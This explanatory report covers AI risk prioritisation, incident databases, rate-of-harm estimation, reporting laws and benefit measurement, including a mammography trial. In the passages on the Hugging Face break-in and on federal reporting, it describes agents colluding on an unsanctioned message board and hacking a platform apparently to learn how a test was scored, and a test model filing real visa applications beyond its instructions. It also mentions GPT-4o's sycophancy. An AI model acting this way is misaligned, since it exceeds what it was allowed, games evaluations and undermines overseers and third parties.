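# Setting priorities in AI safety when both benefits and recorded harms count

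## The decisions, who makes them and the terms they use

Priority-setting in AI safety means choosing which harms from artificial intelligence to tackle first, because nobody has the staff or money to tackle them all. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites a review that merged 74 existing lists of AI risks and sorted most of their 1,725 entries into 24 groups. Some of these harms, such as privacy violations and fraud with faked voices or faces, affect people every day. Others have never happened but would be enormous. For example, forecasters in one tournament put the chance that AI causes human extinction this century at roughly 3%.

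Many AI systems that cause harm also do good, so setting priorities is harder than ranking dangers. A self-driving car can kill a pedestrian, but it can also avoid a crash that a tired driver would have caused. Restricting these cars affects both the harm they cause and the crashes they prevent.

### Three decisions

People who argue about AI priorities often have different decisions in mind. A company decides whether to deploy a system, a government decides which risks to regulate, and a funder decides which research to pay for. The same problem can deserve high priority from a funder and low priority from a government. For example, if nobody knows how to stop chatbots from inventing facts, a law against it will achieve little, but a research grant might achieve a good deal.

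The developer usually makes the first decision about deployment. At OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, an internal group of leaders recommends safeguards, top management approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the outcome, according to the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. The company commits not to release a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies whose policies include safeguards at deployment. These policies are largely voluntary, and OpenAI has written that the leading laboratories mostly set their own rules for these risks. Hospitals, banks and police forces then decide whether to use the finished product.

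Time, skilled testers and computing power are scarce before a launch. A chip that runs safety tests is not serving customers or training the next model. A good deployment decision leaves people better off, after subtracting the harm, than whatever they would have used instead. A company's revenue is an imperfect measure of this benefit because much of the harm falls on people outside the company. Saeri and colleagues see misaligned incentives in their survey results, in which experts judged users and the public most vulnerable to AI risks but held developers and governments most responsible for reducing them.

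Legislatures and public agencies choose which risks to regulate. They are short of inspectors, technical staff and political time, since a parliament that spends a session on one AI bill puts off others. A rule is good if the harm it prevents outweighs its costs, including any benefits it delays or blocks. *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's guide to appraising public spending, sets a similar standard, which is that officials should aim for the most social value a limited budget allows, counting all the benefits, costs and risks that affect people's wellbeing. A regulator also needs a practical way to act on the problem. It may have a clear duty to protect the public from an attack but no means of doing so, for instance because the attackers live abroad and use a model that anyone can download.

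Governments, charities and AI companies fund research. The supply of money, trained researchers and computing power limits how much they can support. A grant succeeds if it leads to knowledge that later reduces harm and that nobody else would have produced as soon, which is difficult to check. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that the field should include all research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI. They find that in practice its members often treat it as the study of catastrophes from future systems and leave bias, misinformation and privacy at the margin. A funder who adopts this narrower definition has ranked those harms lower before estimating any harms or comparing any projects.

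### Terms

All three decisions rely on the same eight terms. The examples below are invented and concern a fleet of driverless taxis.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | An improvement in people's lives or output that would not have happened without the AI system | A taxi brakes for a child whom a human driver would have hit |
| Harm | Damage to people, property, rights or the environment in which an AI system played a part | A taxi breaks a cyclist's leg |
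| Incident | An event in which an AI system led to harm, or in which someone alleges that it did | The collision with the cyclist, which a newspaper blames on the taxi's software |
| Hazard | An event or condition that could plausibly lead to an incident but has not yet done so | The cameras miss pedestrians in dark coats, though no taxi has hit one |
| Exposure | The number of opportunities for harm | The fleet drives 10 million miles in a year |
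| Rate of harm | Harm divided by exposure | Five injuries in 10 million miles, or 0.5 per million miles |
| Counterfactual | What would have happened without the system, rule or grant in question | Human drivers would have injured 12 people over the same miles |
| Expected value | The sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability | A repair with a 1-in-4 chance of preventing eight injuries, and otherwise none, prevents two on average |

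A count of harms means little without a measure of exposure, such as miles travelled. Decades of improvements to safety systems and training have cut air travel deaths per passenger mile 81-fold since 1970, according to the AI Incident Database, a public archive of reported harms. People fly many more miles than they did then, so a bare count of deaths would hide much of the improvement. The harm that would have occurred without the AI system matters as much. Five injuries a year from self-driving taxis is an improvement if human drivers would have caused 12. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary guide from the US standards agency, calls for a human baseline of this sort where AI replaces or assists people, but notes that such baselines are hard to standardise because AI systems do different tasks from humans and do them differently.

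"Incident" is the least settled of the eight terms. It had no agreed definition as of July 2025, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which counts near misses as incidents. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, counts an event as an incident only if it caused harm. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines that harm as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. If such harm was plausible but did not occur, the event is a hazard.

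The AI Incident Database counts more kinds of events as incidents than the OECD does. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, by the database's editors, Atherton and McGregor (2026), allows allegations and near harm, where only something outside the system prevented the damage. They give the example of a robot that behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power. They would call this an incident, while the OECD would call it a hazard. If the robot detects its own fault and shuts down, they would usually leave the event out. Totals from the two collections therefore measure different things, even before accounting for unreported events.

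Atherton and McGregor also ask of each event whether the specific harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without the AI system. This counterfactual connects one injury to one system, which is sensible for an archive, but it cannot show whether the system raised or lowered the number of injuries overall. The archive would list the taxi fleet five times and omit the 12 people whom human drivers would have injured.

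### Rare and severe against frequent and mild

Most guides use "risk" to mean the probability of a harm combined with its severity. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* illustrates this with a chemical plant, where the risk of an explosion is greater if many people live nearby.

Ranking risks by probability times severity can reverse the order given by frequency alone. Suppose bad tax advice from chatbots costs 100,000 people $200 each every year, for a total of $20 million. Suppose an AI-assisted attack on a payment system would cost $10 billion and has a 1-in-100 chance of happening in any year. The attack's expected cost is $100 million a year, five times that of the tax advice, even though no attack would occur in about nine decades out of ten.

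Now suppose nobody knows the probability of an attack. The two problems are equally costly if the yearly chance is 1 in 500. One expert says it is 1 in 20, which makes the expected cost $500 million. Another says 1 in 10,000, which makes it $1 million. The attack is 25 times as important as the tax advice under the first estimate and a twentieth as important under the second, although the size of the loss is the same in both.

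Averaging the two estimates gives the higher one most of the influence. Even a regulator who gives it only a 4% chance of being right would have to rank the attack first. This may be reasonable, since people buy insurance against fires that will probably never happen. But it also lets anyone who can describe a large enough disaster move it to the top of the ranking with a guess.

The guides offer limited help here. The international standards body ISO (2018) acknowledges in its general risk standard, ISO 31000, that highly uncertain events can be hard to quantify, and it recommends combining several techniques when the consequences are severe. NIST warns that a risk that can't be measured is not necessarily high or low. In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) prefer to rank harms by severity without putting numbers on them, partly because people who grade incidents often disagree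 about the scores. This avoids false precision, but a ranking doesn't show how many $200 losses add up to one $10 billion loss, and the choice between the tax advice and the attack depends on that number.

### What the standard guides advise

NIST and ISO both start from a risk's likelihood and impact. NIST tells organisations to decide which risks to treat first based on impact, likelihood and available resources. *Framing Risk* (2023), an excerpt from NIST's framework, says the highest risks in a given setting call for the most urgent attention and the most thorough process. NIST makes one exception to this ranking: where severe harm is already occurring or a catastrophic risk is present, development and deployment should stop until the organisation can manage the risk. NIST leaves others to decide how much risk is acceptable.

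ISO's process is similar. An organisation estimates the likelihood and consequences of each risk, compares the result with criteria it set in advance, and decides whether to act. Saeri and colleagues summarise the advice as ranking risks by likelihood-weighted impact and then allocating effort in proportion to expected harm. Allocating effort this way goes further than ISO's own instructions on treating risks, which are to balance what a treatment would achieve against its cost and disadvantages.

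The difference can be large. In the earlier example of the tax advice and the payment attack, the attack's probability is again 1 in 100. If a regulator spent its budget on tax advice, it could prevent half the losses from bad advice, saving $10 million a year. If it spent the same budget on preventing the attack, it would lower the attack's probability by only a twentieth, for an expected saving of $5 million. A regulator that spent in proportion to expected harm would put five dollars into preventing the attack for every dollar it put into tax advice, even though the money would save twice as much when spent on tax advice.

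Ranking risks by likelihood and impact also leaves out the benefits of the risky systems. Suppose two systems each cause ten deaths a year, but one also prevents 200 deaths a year and the other saves office workers a few minutes a day. They would rank equally. A rule that halved the use of both would prevent five deaths a year from the office system, and workers would lose a little time. It would also prevent five deaths from the life-saving system, but 100 people whom that system would have saved would die.

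The guides do consider benefits. NIST asks organisations to document the good a system is likely to do, estimate the likelihood and size of both helpful and harmful impacts, and decide on that basis whether to proceed. According to the European Union Agency for Railways' glossary entry *Risk*, ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and that effect may be positive. Organisations therefore weigh benefits when deciding whether to deploy a system, but not when deciding which risks to treat first. This probably does little damage inside a company, where the same managers make both decisions about the same product. But a regulator that compares hospitals with cars has no earlier step in which someone weighed the benefits for it.

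ISO has a third edition of its standard in draft. NIST is rewriting its framework after the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 instructed it to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Edits like these affect priorities too, since an organisation that works from a list is unlikely to rank a harm missing from it.

### A regulator with four problems and staff for two

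Consider a national regulator that can afford to work on two problems and has four in front of it.

The first is how chatbots reply to users who are thinking about suicide. In each such conversation, a reply might push the user closer to suicide or lead them to help. The second is the use of AI in cancer screening, where exposure is the number of patients screened and a mistake can mean a missed tumour or a false alarm. The third is driverless cars, where miles driven are an obvious measure of exposure and human drivers are an obvious comparison. The last is AI-assisted cyberattacks, in which criminals or governments use AI to break into computer systems. Defenders can use similar tools to find the weaknesses first. It is unclear whether to measure exposure by attempted attacks, capable attackers, or machines within their reach.

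This regulator neither builds AI systems nor funds laboratories, so it mostly has to work with the companies' release decisions and the existing research. It wants to pick the two problems where its work would improve people's lives most, compared with leaving them alone. If it considered only likelihood and impact, it would pick the two with the largest expected harm. To choose better, it needs a rate of harm for each problem, an estimate of the benefits, and some idea of how much its own action would change the harm or the benefits.

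It will find some of these harder to get than others. For harms that have never occurred, it must rely on judgement, such as the estimates that Saeri and colleagues gathered from 272 experts in a Delphi study. In this kind of survey, participants answer in rounds, see one another's anonymous answers and may revise their own. For harms that have occurred, it can start with an incident database, though such databases do not normally include the conversations, scans or journeys in which nothing went wrong.

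## Turning incident reports into rates of harm

The AI Incident Database lists 362 incidents for 2025 and 233 for 2024, a rise of 55%. Monthly totals in the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor have also risen, with a peak of 435. A regulator would need a measure of exposure to conclude from these figures that AI became about 50% more dangerous in a year.

### How the two databases find incidents

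Both collections depend mainly on the news. Volunteers send articles, court filings and social media posts to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide which of them describe an incident. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database had received 5,866 submissions by the time it held 1,460 incidents. Of those submissions, 4,932 came from 123 named people. Most contributors submit whatever they come across in their reading, though some set up keyword alerts. The number of recorded incidents therefore depends partly on how much spare time a small group of people has.

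The OECD's monitor is automated and much larger, with 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards at the same count. A news service groups articles about the same event, and language models sort the groups into incidents, hazards and unrelated material. The software processes news in four-day windows, so articles about one event can become separate entries if they appear further apart, such as reports of a death and of the resulting lawsuit a year later.

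The monitor also picks up articles about trends rather than single events. When Mengesha and colleagues searched it for American cases from 2025 in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, they found 77 matching entries. After they removed duplicates and trend pieces, three cases remained.

### What a count mixes together

Any count of incidents, Mengesha and colleagues argue, combines how readily people report harm, how much they use the systems, and how often each use does harm. As an equation:

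recorded incidents = exposure × rate of harm × share of harms recorded

Suppose use of AI tripled between 2024 and 2025 while the share of harms that were recorded stayed the same. The rate of harm would then have fallen by almost half despite the 55% rise, because 1.55 divided by 3 is 0.52. If use stayed the same but journalists became twice as likely to cover each case, the rate would have fallen by 22%. If neither changed, the rate would have risen by 55%, but it is hard to believe that neither changed between these two years.

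Percentages taken from incident collections have the same problem. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 events involving AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by operating software tools. Someone suffered real harm in 24% of the records where a generative system took the action. That figure mostly reflects who published the records, rather than the chance that an agent's misstep does damage. Research demonstrations and warnings about vulnerabilities make up 285 of the 487 records, and only five of those involved real harm, compared with 179 of the other 202.

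If security researchers published less, the share of records with real harm would go up without any agent becoming more dangerous. Leaving out the ten sources with the most records raises that share from 24% to 40%. Kumar and colleagues therefore warn against using the catalogue to estimate failure rates.

### Harms that rarely reach a database

Before a harm appears in a database, someone has to notice it, connect it to AI, keep a record and tell a person who will report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition of an incident. The losses compound, so if half of the remaining cases were lost at each of these six steps (an invented figure), one case in 64 would appear in the database.

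The proportion of harms that actually get reported varies greatly between kinds of harm. Mengesha and colleagues expect good coverage of a chatbot reply that shocks an American user and goes viral, or of a fatal driverless-car crash that a regulator investigates. They contrast these with a credit-scoring model that penalises residents of certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country. No victim can afford to pursue the matter, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the problem. Harms that are slow, private or spread thinly over many people tend to go unreported in this way.

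For the regulator with four problems, this unevenness matters more than the undercount. If the databases missed the same share of every harm, ranking by count would still put the problems in the right order. But a car crash has a time, a place and often a police report, whereas a conversation with a chatbot is private, and a patient with a missed tumour may never learn that software read the scan. Ranking by count would therefore push driverless cars up the list simply because their crashes are easier to record.

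Companies hold some of the missing information, though their monitoring has gaps. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

Public records also seldom show why an incident happened. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) notes that voluntary databases usually lack an agent's written reasoning and other sensitive data. Even full access may not be enough to identify the cause. When an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, the company could only suggest that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, might have combined to cause this.

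### Who has to report what

A legal duty to report should raise the share of harms that are recorded, at least for the events it covers. The table lists the main duties, as described by Mengesha et al. and Sidhu et al. The EU uses "high-risk" for systems that serve sensitive purposes such as hiring or credit scoring. "Frontier" models are the most advanced general-purpose models.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report |
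|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and deployers | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers of models that pose a "systemic risk" | Serious incidents, to the EU's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | A handful of frontier developers | Death or injury from theft of or tampering with a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; death or injury from loss of control; deception by a model that gets round its developer's controls and materially raises catastrophic risk |
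| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | A handful of frontier developers | The same events as in California |

The EU requires incidents involving high-risk systems to be reported within two days if they disrupt infrastructure, ten days if they cause a death and 15 days otherwise. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. An earlier version of New York's law set the threshold for harm at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, but legislators later adopted California's definition.

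These laws will do little to help people outside government calculate rates of harm. None of them requires authorities to publish the reports, and even a complete set of reports would not measure exposure. The American laws also exclude most everyday harm. A suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot would probably not qualify in California, because nobody stole the model or lost control of it.

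Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, criticise New York's law for defining frontier models by the money and computing power used to train them, because smaller models can be dangerous too. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed that AI models anyone can download could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. The developer of such a model can't easily see what other people's copies are doing, so Matias and Zhang want reporting duties to cover everyone in the chain from developer to user. They add that the law gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, and suggest making reports cheaper to file.

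### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly, it seemed, to find out how the test was scored.

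California officials said the break-in did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. Judging by the law's wording, this is because loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and breaking into a company's computers does not normally injure anyone. Deception that injures no one also counts, but only if it materially raises the risk of a catastrophe.

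The state evidently considered the event serious. In November it sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, November 2026). The same event could therefore support a lawsuit by the state even though the state's reporting law did not cover it.

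OpenAI notified EU authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of what developers learn with the rest of the industry. GovAI recommends both. It also recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use, and trying out legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. The public learned of this and similar break-ins from company announcements, victims, government testers and independent researchers. Incident databases draw on much the same mix of sources.

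### Federal steps since October 2026

The US government began demanding reports in October 2026, after Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, disclosed that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The model had been instructed to fill in a practice form, but it found the real form after the practice one failed to load.

The White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, declared that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The task force stated no penalty or means of enforcement, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* (2026).

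A few days later the task force assigned Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a reporting process. The next day, NIST and two federal security agencies published voluntary practices. These define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions and compromises its operator's safeguards, even if nobody outside the company is harmed. The agencies define near misses separately and offer channels for sharing information on both. Hoefer thinks the visa applications look like a control incident. On a plain reading of the definition, the Hugging Face break-in does too.

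At a meeting of Trump's AI task force in mid-November, Michael was still reporting progress on national standards for these reports, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). Officials at the meeting also urged agencies to limit companies' legal liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months to encourage reporting, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني* (2026), an Arabic account of a Bloomberg report. On 3 December the White House announced deadlines for the companies that had signed its non-binding AI accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists deadlines for hiring auditors and setting internal controls, but none for reporting incidents.

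Binding rules would have to come from Congress, where several proposals were pending. A House bill from June would give developers seven days to report dangerous incidents to the Commerce Department (Gladewater Mirror, *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, 2026). A Senate bill from September would give the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers 72 hours to report acute national security risks (The Vanguard USA, *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security*, 2026). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, one of which included incident reporting. None had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

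If these efforts succeed, future counts will be harder to compare with past ones. Recorded incidents would jump in the year companies started reporting near misses, even if their agents behaved no worse. Limits on liability would probably raise the number further. Anyone who uses the counts will have to treat the start of each new reporting duty as a break in the series.

### What companies tell their investors

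US securities filings give some idea of what compulsory disclosure captures. Companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission must describe their material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compares the AI risks in these filings with harms involving the companies' systems.

The researchers merged three public databases into 9,001 incidents dating from 2016 to September 2026, and collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or deployed the AI systems involved. Language models sorted the incidents and the AI risks in the filings into the same 24 types of risk, and human coders checked samples. For 1,901 incidents, a company had filed both before and after it, so the researchers could see whether the company had disclosed that type of risk before the incident and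 whether it did so in its next filing.

In 950 cases, half of the total, the type of risk appeared neither before nor after. It appeared both before and after in 845 cases, only after in 99, and only before in seven. The companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents themselves.

Filings covered 67% of system failures, such as false output and security holes, but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation and damage to the news media. For example, in November 2024 the Gemini chatbot made by Alphabet, Google's parent company, told a student to die, a type of risk that Alphabet's filings had disclosed. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, but the filings had not mentioned this type of risk.

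Allmendinger and colleagues think the disclosure gap exists because an injured customer can sue, which makes the injury a risk to investors, while no individual has a claim over the decline of public debate. The gap also appears within single firms, so a few unusually open companies do not seem to explain it. Alphabet had disclosed the relevant type of risk in advance for 66% of its system failures and for none of its harms to society. The overall share of incidents missing from filings fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but coverage of harms to society has barely improved.

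The matching of incidents to filings is lenient, because a general sentence about a company's AI can count as disclosure of a specific harm. The true coverage is therefore probably below half. Five companies account for 76% of the matched incidents, and the sample leaves out private firms such as OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any sampled company except Alphabet. The researchers also had no data on what the incidents cost companies, so they can't tell whether an undisclosed harm cost a company little or whether the company kept quiet about a large loss. Even so, the filings look unlikely to fill the gaps in the databases, since they are weakest on the same diffuse harms.

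### From a count to a rate

Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to work with these patchy records. They borrow from epidemiology, where researchers also have to use incomplete reports to estimate how often harm occurs. Working through one question this way takes an hour or two.

The analyst first writes a precise "monitoring question" that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which harmful event to count, and over what period. For chatbots and self-harm, the question covers conversations in which US users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The analyst counts how many of these there are per calendar year in which the chatbot encourages such thoughts or acts, or fails to discourage them. Counting deaths instead of replies could lead to a different conclusion about the same chatbots.

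The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods, preferably from a direct measurement by an authoritative source, such as official crash reports. Otherwise, the analyst combines partial sources. If those provide too little evidence, experts suggest a plausible range, and the analyst abstains if that range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts can't agree. The result is only as trustworthy as the weaker of the two estimates. Incident databases provide a minimum for the harm, on the reasoning that the true number cannot be lower than the number on record.

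Finally, the analyst divides harm by exposure in each period and compares the trends. Each combination has a name.

| | Rate of harm rising | Rate of harm falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rising** | Escalating: urgent attention | Mitigating: keep monitoring |
| **Exposure falling** | Concentrating: targeted protection | Receding: continue as before |

If the analyst can't determine one of the trends, the problem is "unclassifiable". The labels describe only the direction of change. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that a "mitigating" problem can do far more damage than an "escalating" one, so a regulator should not use these labels to rank problems.

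### Chatbots and suicidal users

No public source counts the relevant conversations, so Mengesha and colleagues built their estimate from partial data, much of it from OpenAI. In October 2025 the company said about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues applied this percentage to their estimate of weekly chatbot users in the United States, which grew from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.

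OpenAI had also tested how often its models gave undesired replies in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. From those results, Mengesha and colleagues inferred that 60% of replies were bad until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October, after OpenAI had introduced and then updated a new model. Adding up the months gives these totals:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 divided by 2024 |
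|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | 3 |
| Conversations with bad replies | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.67 |
| Rate of harm | 60% | 33% | 0.56 |

Bad replies rose by two-thirds while the rate fell by 44%, which puts the problem in the "mitigating" class. The paper prints the last calculation inverted, as 3 divided by 1.7, but its answer of 0.55 is about right. Someone who looked only at the total would conclude that chatbots had become more dangerous, but they might miss the 1.6 million additional bad replies if they looked only at the rate.

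Mengesha and colleagues assumed that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. They then drew values at random from these ranges many times and classified each result. The final weights were 58.6% for "mitigating", 31.6% for "unclassifiable" and 9.8% for "escalating".

Under the paper's formulas, the rate falls in about 82% of the draws and rises in about 14%, so the odds that it fell are about six to one if the model of error is right. To get these weights, the method subtracts the 14% from the 82% as a penalty for uncertainty about the direction, divides the remaining 68% between the named classes, and counts everything else as "unclassifiable". The 31.6% weight on "unclassifiable" therefore does not mean there is a one-in-three chance that the rate stayed flat.

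The error factors are rough guesses. If the factor for harm were three instead of two, the weight on "mitigating" would fall to about 39% and the weight on "unclassifiable" would rise to about 49%.

A more serious weakness is that the whole decline in the rate is based on OpenAI's tests of its own models. Mengesha and colleagues assumed that other companies' chatbots improved at the same pace, though Google, whose Gemini is the second most popular, had published no comparable figures by May 2026. If other companies' chatbots handled a third of the conversations and kept giving bad replies 60% of the time, the overall rate for 2025 would be about 42%, with 5 million bad replies. That would still be an improvement on 2024.

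The size of the problem is much less certain than its trend. OpenAI's percentages come from deliberately challenging conversations, in which models presumably do worse than usual. If the true rate was a tenth as high in both years, there were 400,000 bad replies in 2025 instead of 4 million, but the trend was the same. Mengesha and colleagues count this as a strength of their method, since a constant bias cancels out in comparisons between years. The bias would still distort a regulator's comparison of chatbots with cars. No one knows how many of the bad replies led to an injury or a death.

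The average may also hide a group for whom things are getting worse. Most of the prominent suicide cases involve teenagers. Many teenagers use services such as Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters and tend to agree with the user, and OpenAI's figures may not represent those services well.

The incident databases added little. In the AI Incident Database, a language model found two matching incidents in 2024 and 12 in 2025, but it estimated between 10,014 and 110,025 cases of harm for 2025. Nearly all of those cases came from two entries that did not describe individual events. One concerned OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts, which measures exposure, not bad replies. Figures like these can't serve as a minimum until someone has read the entries behind them.

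### Cyberattacks, scams and car crashes

The method failed for deliberate attacks. Mengesha and colleagues asked how many large financial firms suffer data breaches after AI-assisted attacks. Their main source, an annual report by the telecoms company Verizon, lists 117 breaches at such firms in the first year and 50 in the second. Over the same period, breaches across the financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The researchers attribute the apparent drop at large firms mostly to noise and to changes in which organisations supplied Verizon with data.

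Exposure was even harder to estimate. Almost every recorded event at a large firm was a successful breach, most likely because firms deal with failed attacks internally. No source separates the attacks that involved AI from the rest. Mengesha and colleagues had neither a harm trend nor an exposure trend, so they abstained.

The data on investment scams with deepfakes, which are AI-generated imitations of real people's faces or voices, have similar problems. Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud of all kinds rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025. About 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI, but the 2024 report has no dedicated section on AI. Older surveys suggest that only about 5% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or a consumer bureau. Nobody knows how many scam messages people received and ignored. Mengesha and colleagues suspect that attempts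 grew faster than losses, which would mean the rate of harm fell, but they did not consider the figures good enough to classify.

Drivers and chatbot users leave some record of their ordinary activity, but attackers do not report their failed attempts. The label "unclassifiable" is therefore no reason for the regulator to rank cyberattacks last. The regulator will have to obtain the confidential breach reports that financial firms already give to governments, or rely on experts' estimates.

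Driverless cars have the best data of the cases Mengesha and colleagues worked through. The US road safety agency requires companies to report certain crashes, and it recorded 537 in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Most involved property damage rather than injury. The cars drove an estimated 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so the rate fell from about 9.4 crashes per million miles to about 5.5. The classifier gave "mitigating" a weight of 91%.

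The mileage for 2025 is the weak point. Mengesha and colleagues derived it from Waymo's total and a guess at Waymo's share of all driverless miles, the average of 49% and 68%. A share of 49% would give about 4.4 crashes per million miles and a share of 68% about 7.5, both lower than the 2024 rate. None of these rates is adjusted for the crashes that human drivers would have had over the same miles, which Mengesha and colleagues say a full analysis should subtract.

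## Measuring the benefits of deployment

Benefits need a counterfactual, just as crash rates do. In a Swedish trial of breast screening, radiologists who used AI found cancer in 338 women, and radiologists without AI found it in 262 women from a group of about the same size, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Trial results surpass expectations*. AI's contribution was the difference, 76 women. Similarly, a chatbot company that counts every user who felt better after a conversation overstates the benefit, because some of them would otherwise have felt better after phoning a friend.

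### Ranking the evidence

Nobody can observe the same year both with and without an AI system, so researchers have to estimate one side of the comparison. The table lists methods for doing this from most to least reliable.

| Evidence | Where the counterfactual comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | A second group, chosen by lot, that goes without the system | Slow, and covers one setting and one version |
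| Matched comparison | Similar people, places or trips without the system | The two sides may differ in ways nobody measured |
| User survey | Users' guesses about how they would have managed otherwise | People may misjudge how much a tool helps them |
| Projection | A model, or the system's score on a test | Real users may behave differently from the model |

Projected benefits can be badly wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial in which doctors diagnosed written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and doctors without it scored 74%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so a hospital might have expected a large improvement from giving doctors access to it.

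The ranking holds only when the methods measure the same outcome. A trial that measures minutes saved may be less useful to a regulator than a matched comparison that counts injuries. Trials also go out of date. The Swedish trial enrolled women in 2021 and 2022, but its main result did not appear until January 2026.

### Breast screening in Sweden

In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), software determined whether one or two radiologists read each scan in the AI group, and helped them spot suspicious areas. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women randomly assigned to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. The researchers excluded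 19 from the analysis.

The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose between rounds or within two years of the last round. They tend to be aggressive, so a fall in their number is a good sign that screening works.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
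| Sensitivity (share of known cancers that screening caught) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI. Both ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* and Science Media Centre Spain's (2026) summary of the trial attribute this difference to AI. But the rates correspond to roughly 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a difference of 11 women among more than 100,000. The ratio of the rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are consistent with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in about four out of ten trials.

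MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which means it tested whether the new method was worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance, in this case 20%. The top of the confidence interval was an 18% increase in interval cancers, so AI-supported screening met the standard for non-inferiority. The trial would have shown that AI reduced interval cancers only if every value in the interval had been a decrease. An expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, correctly describes the 12% difference as nonsignificant.

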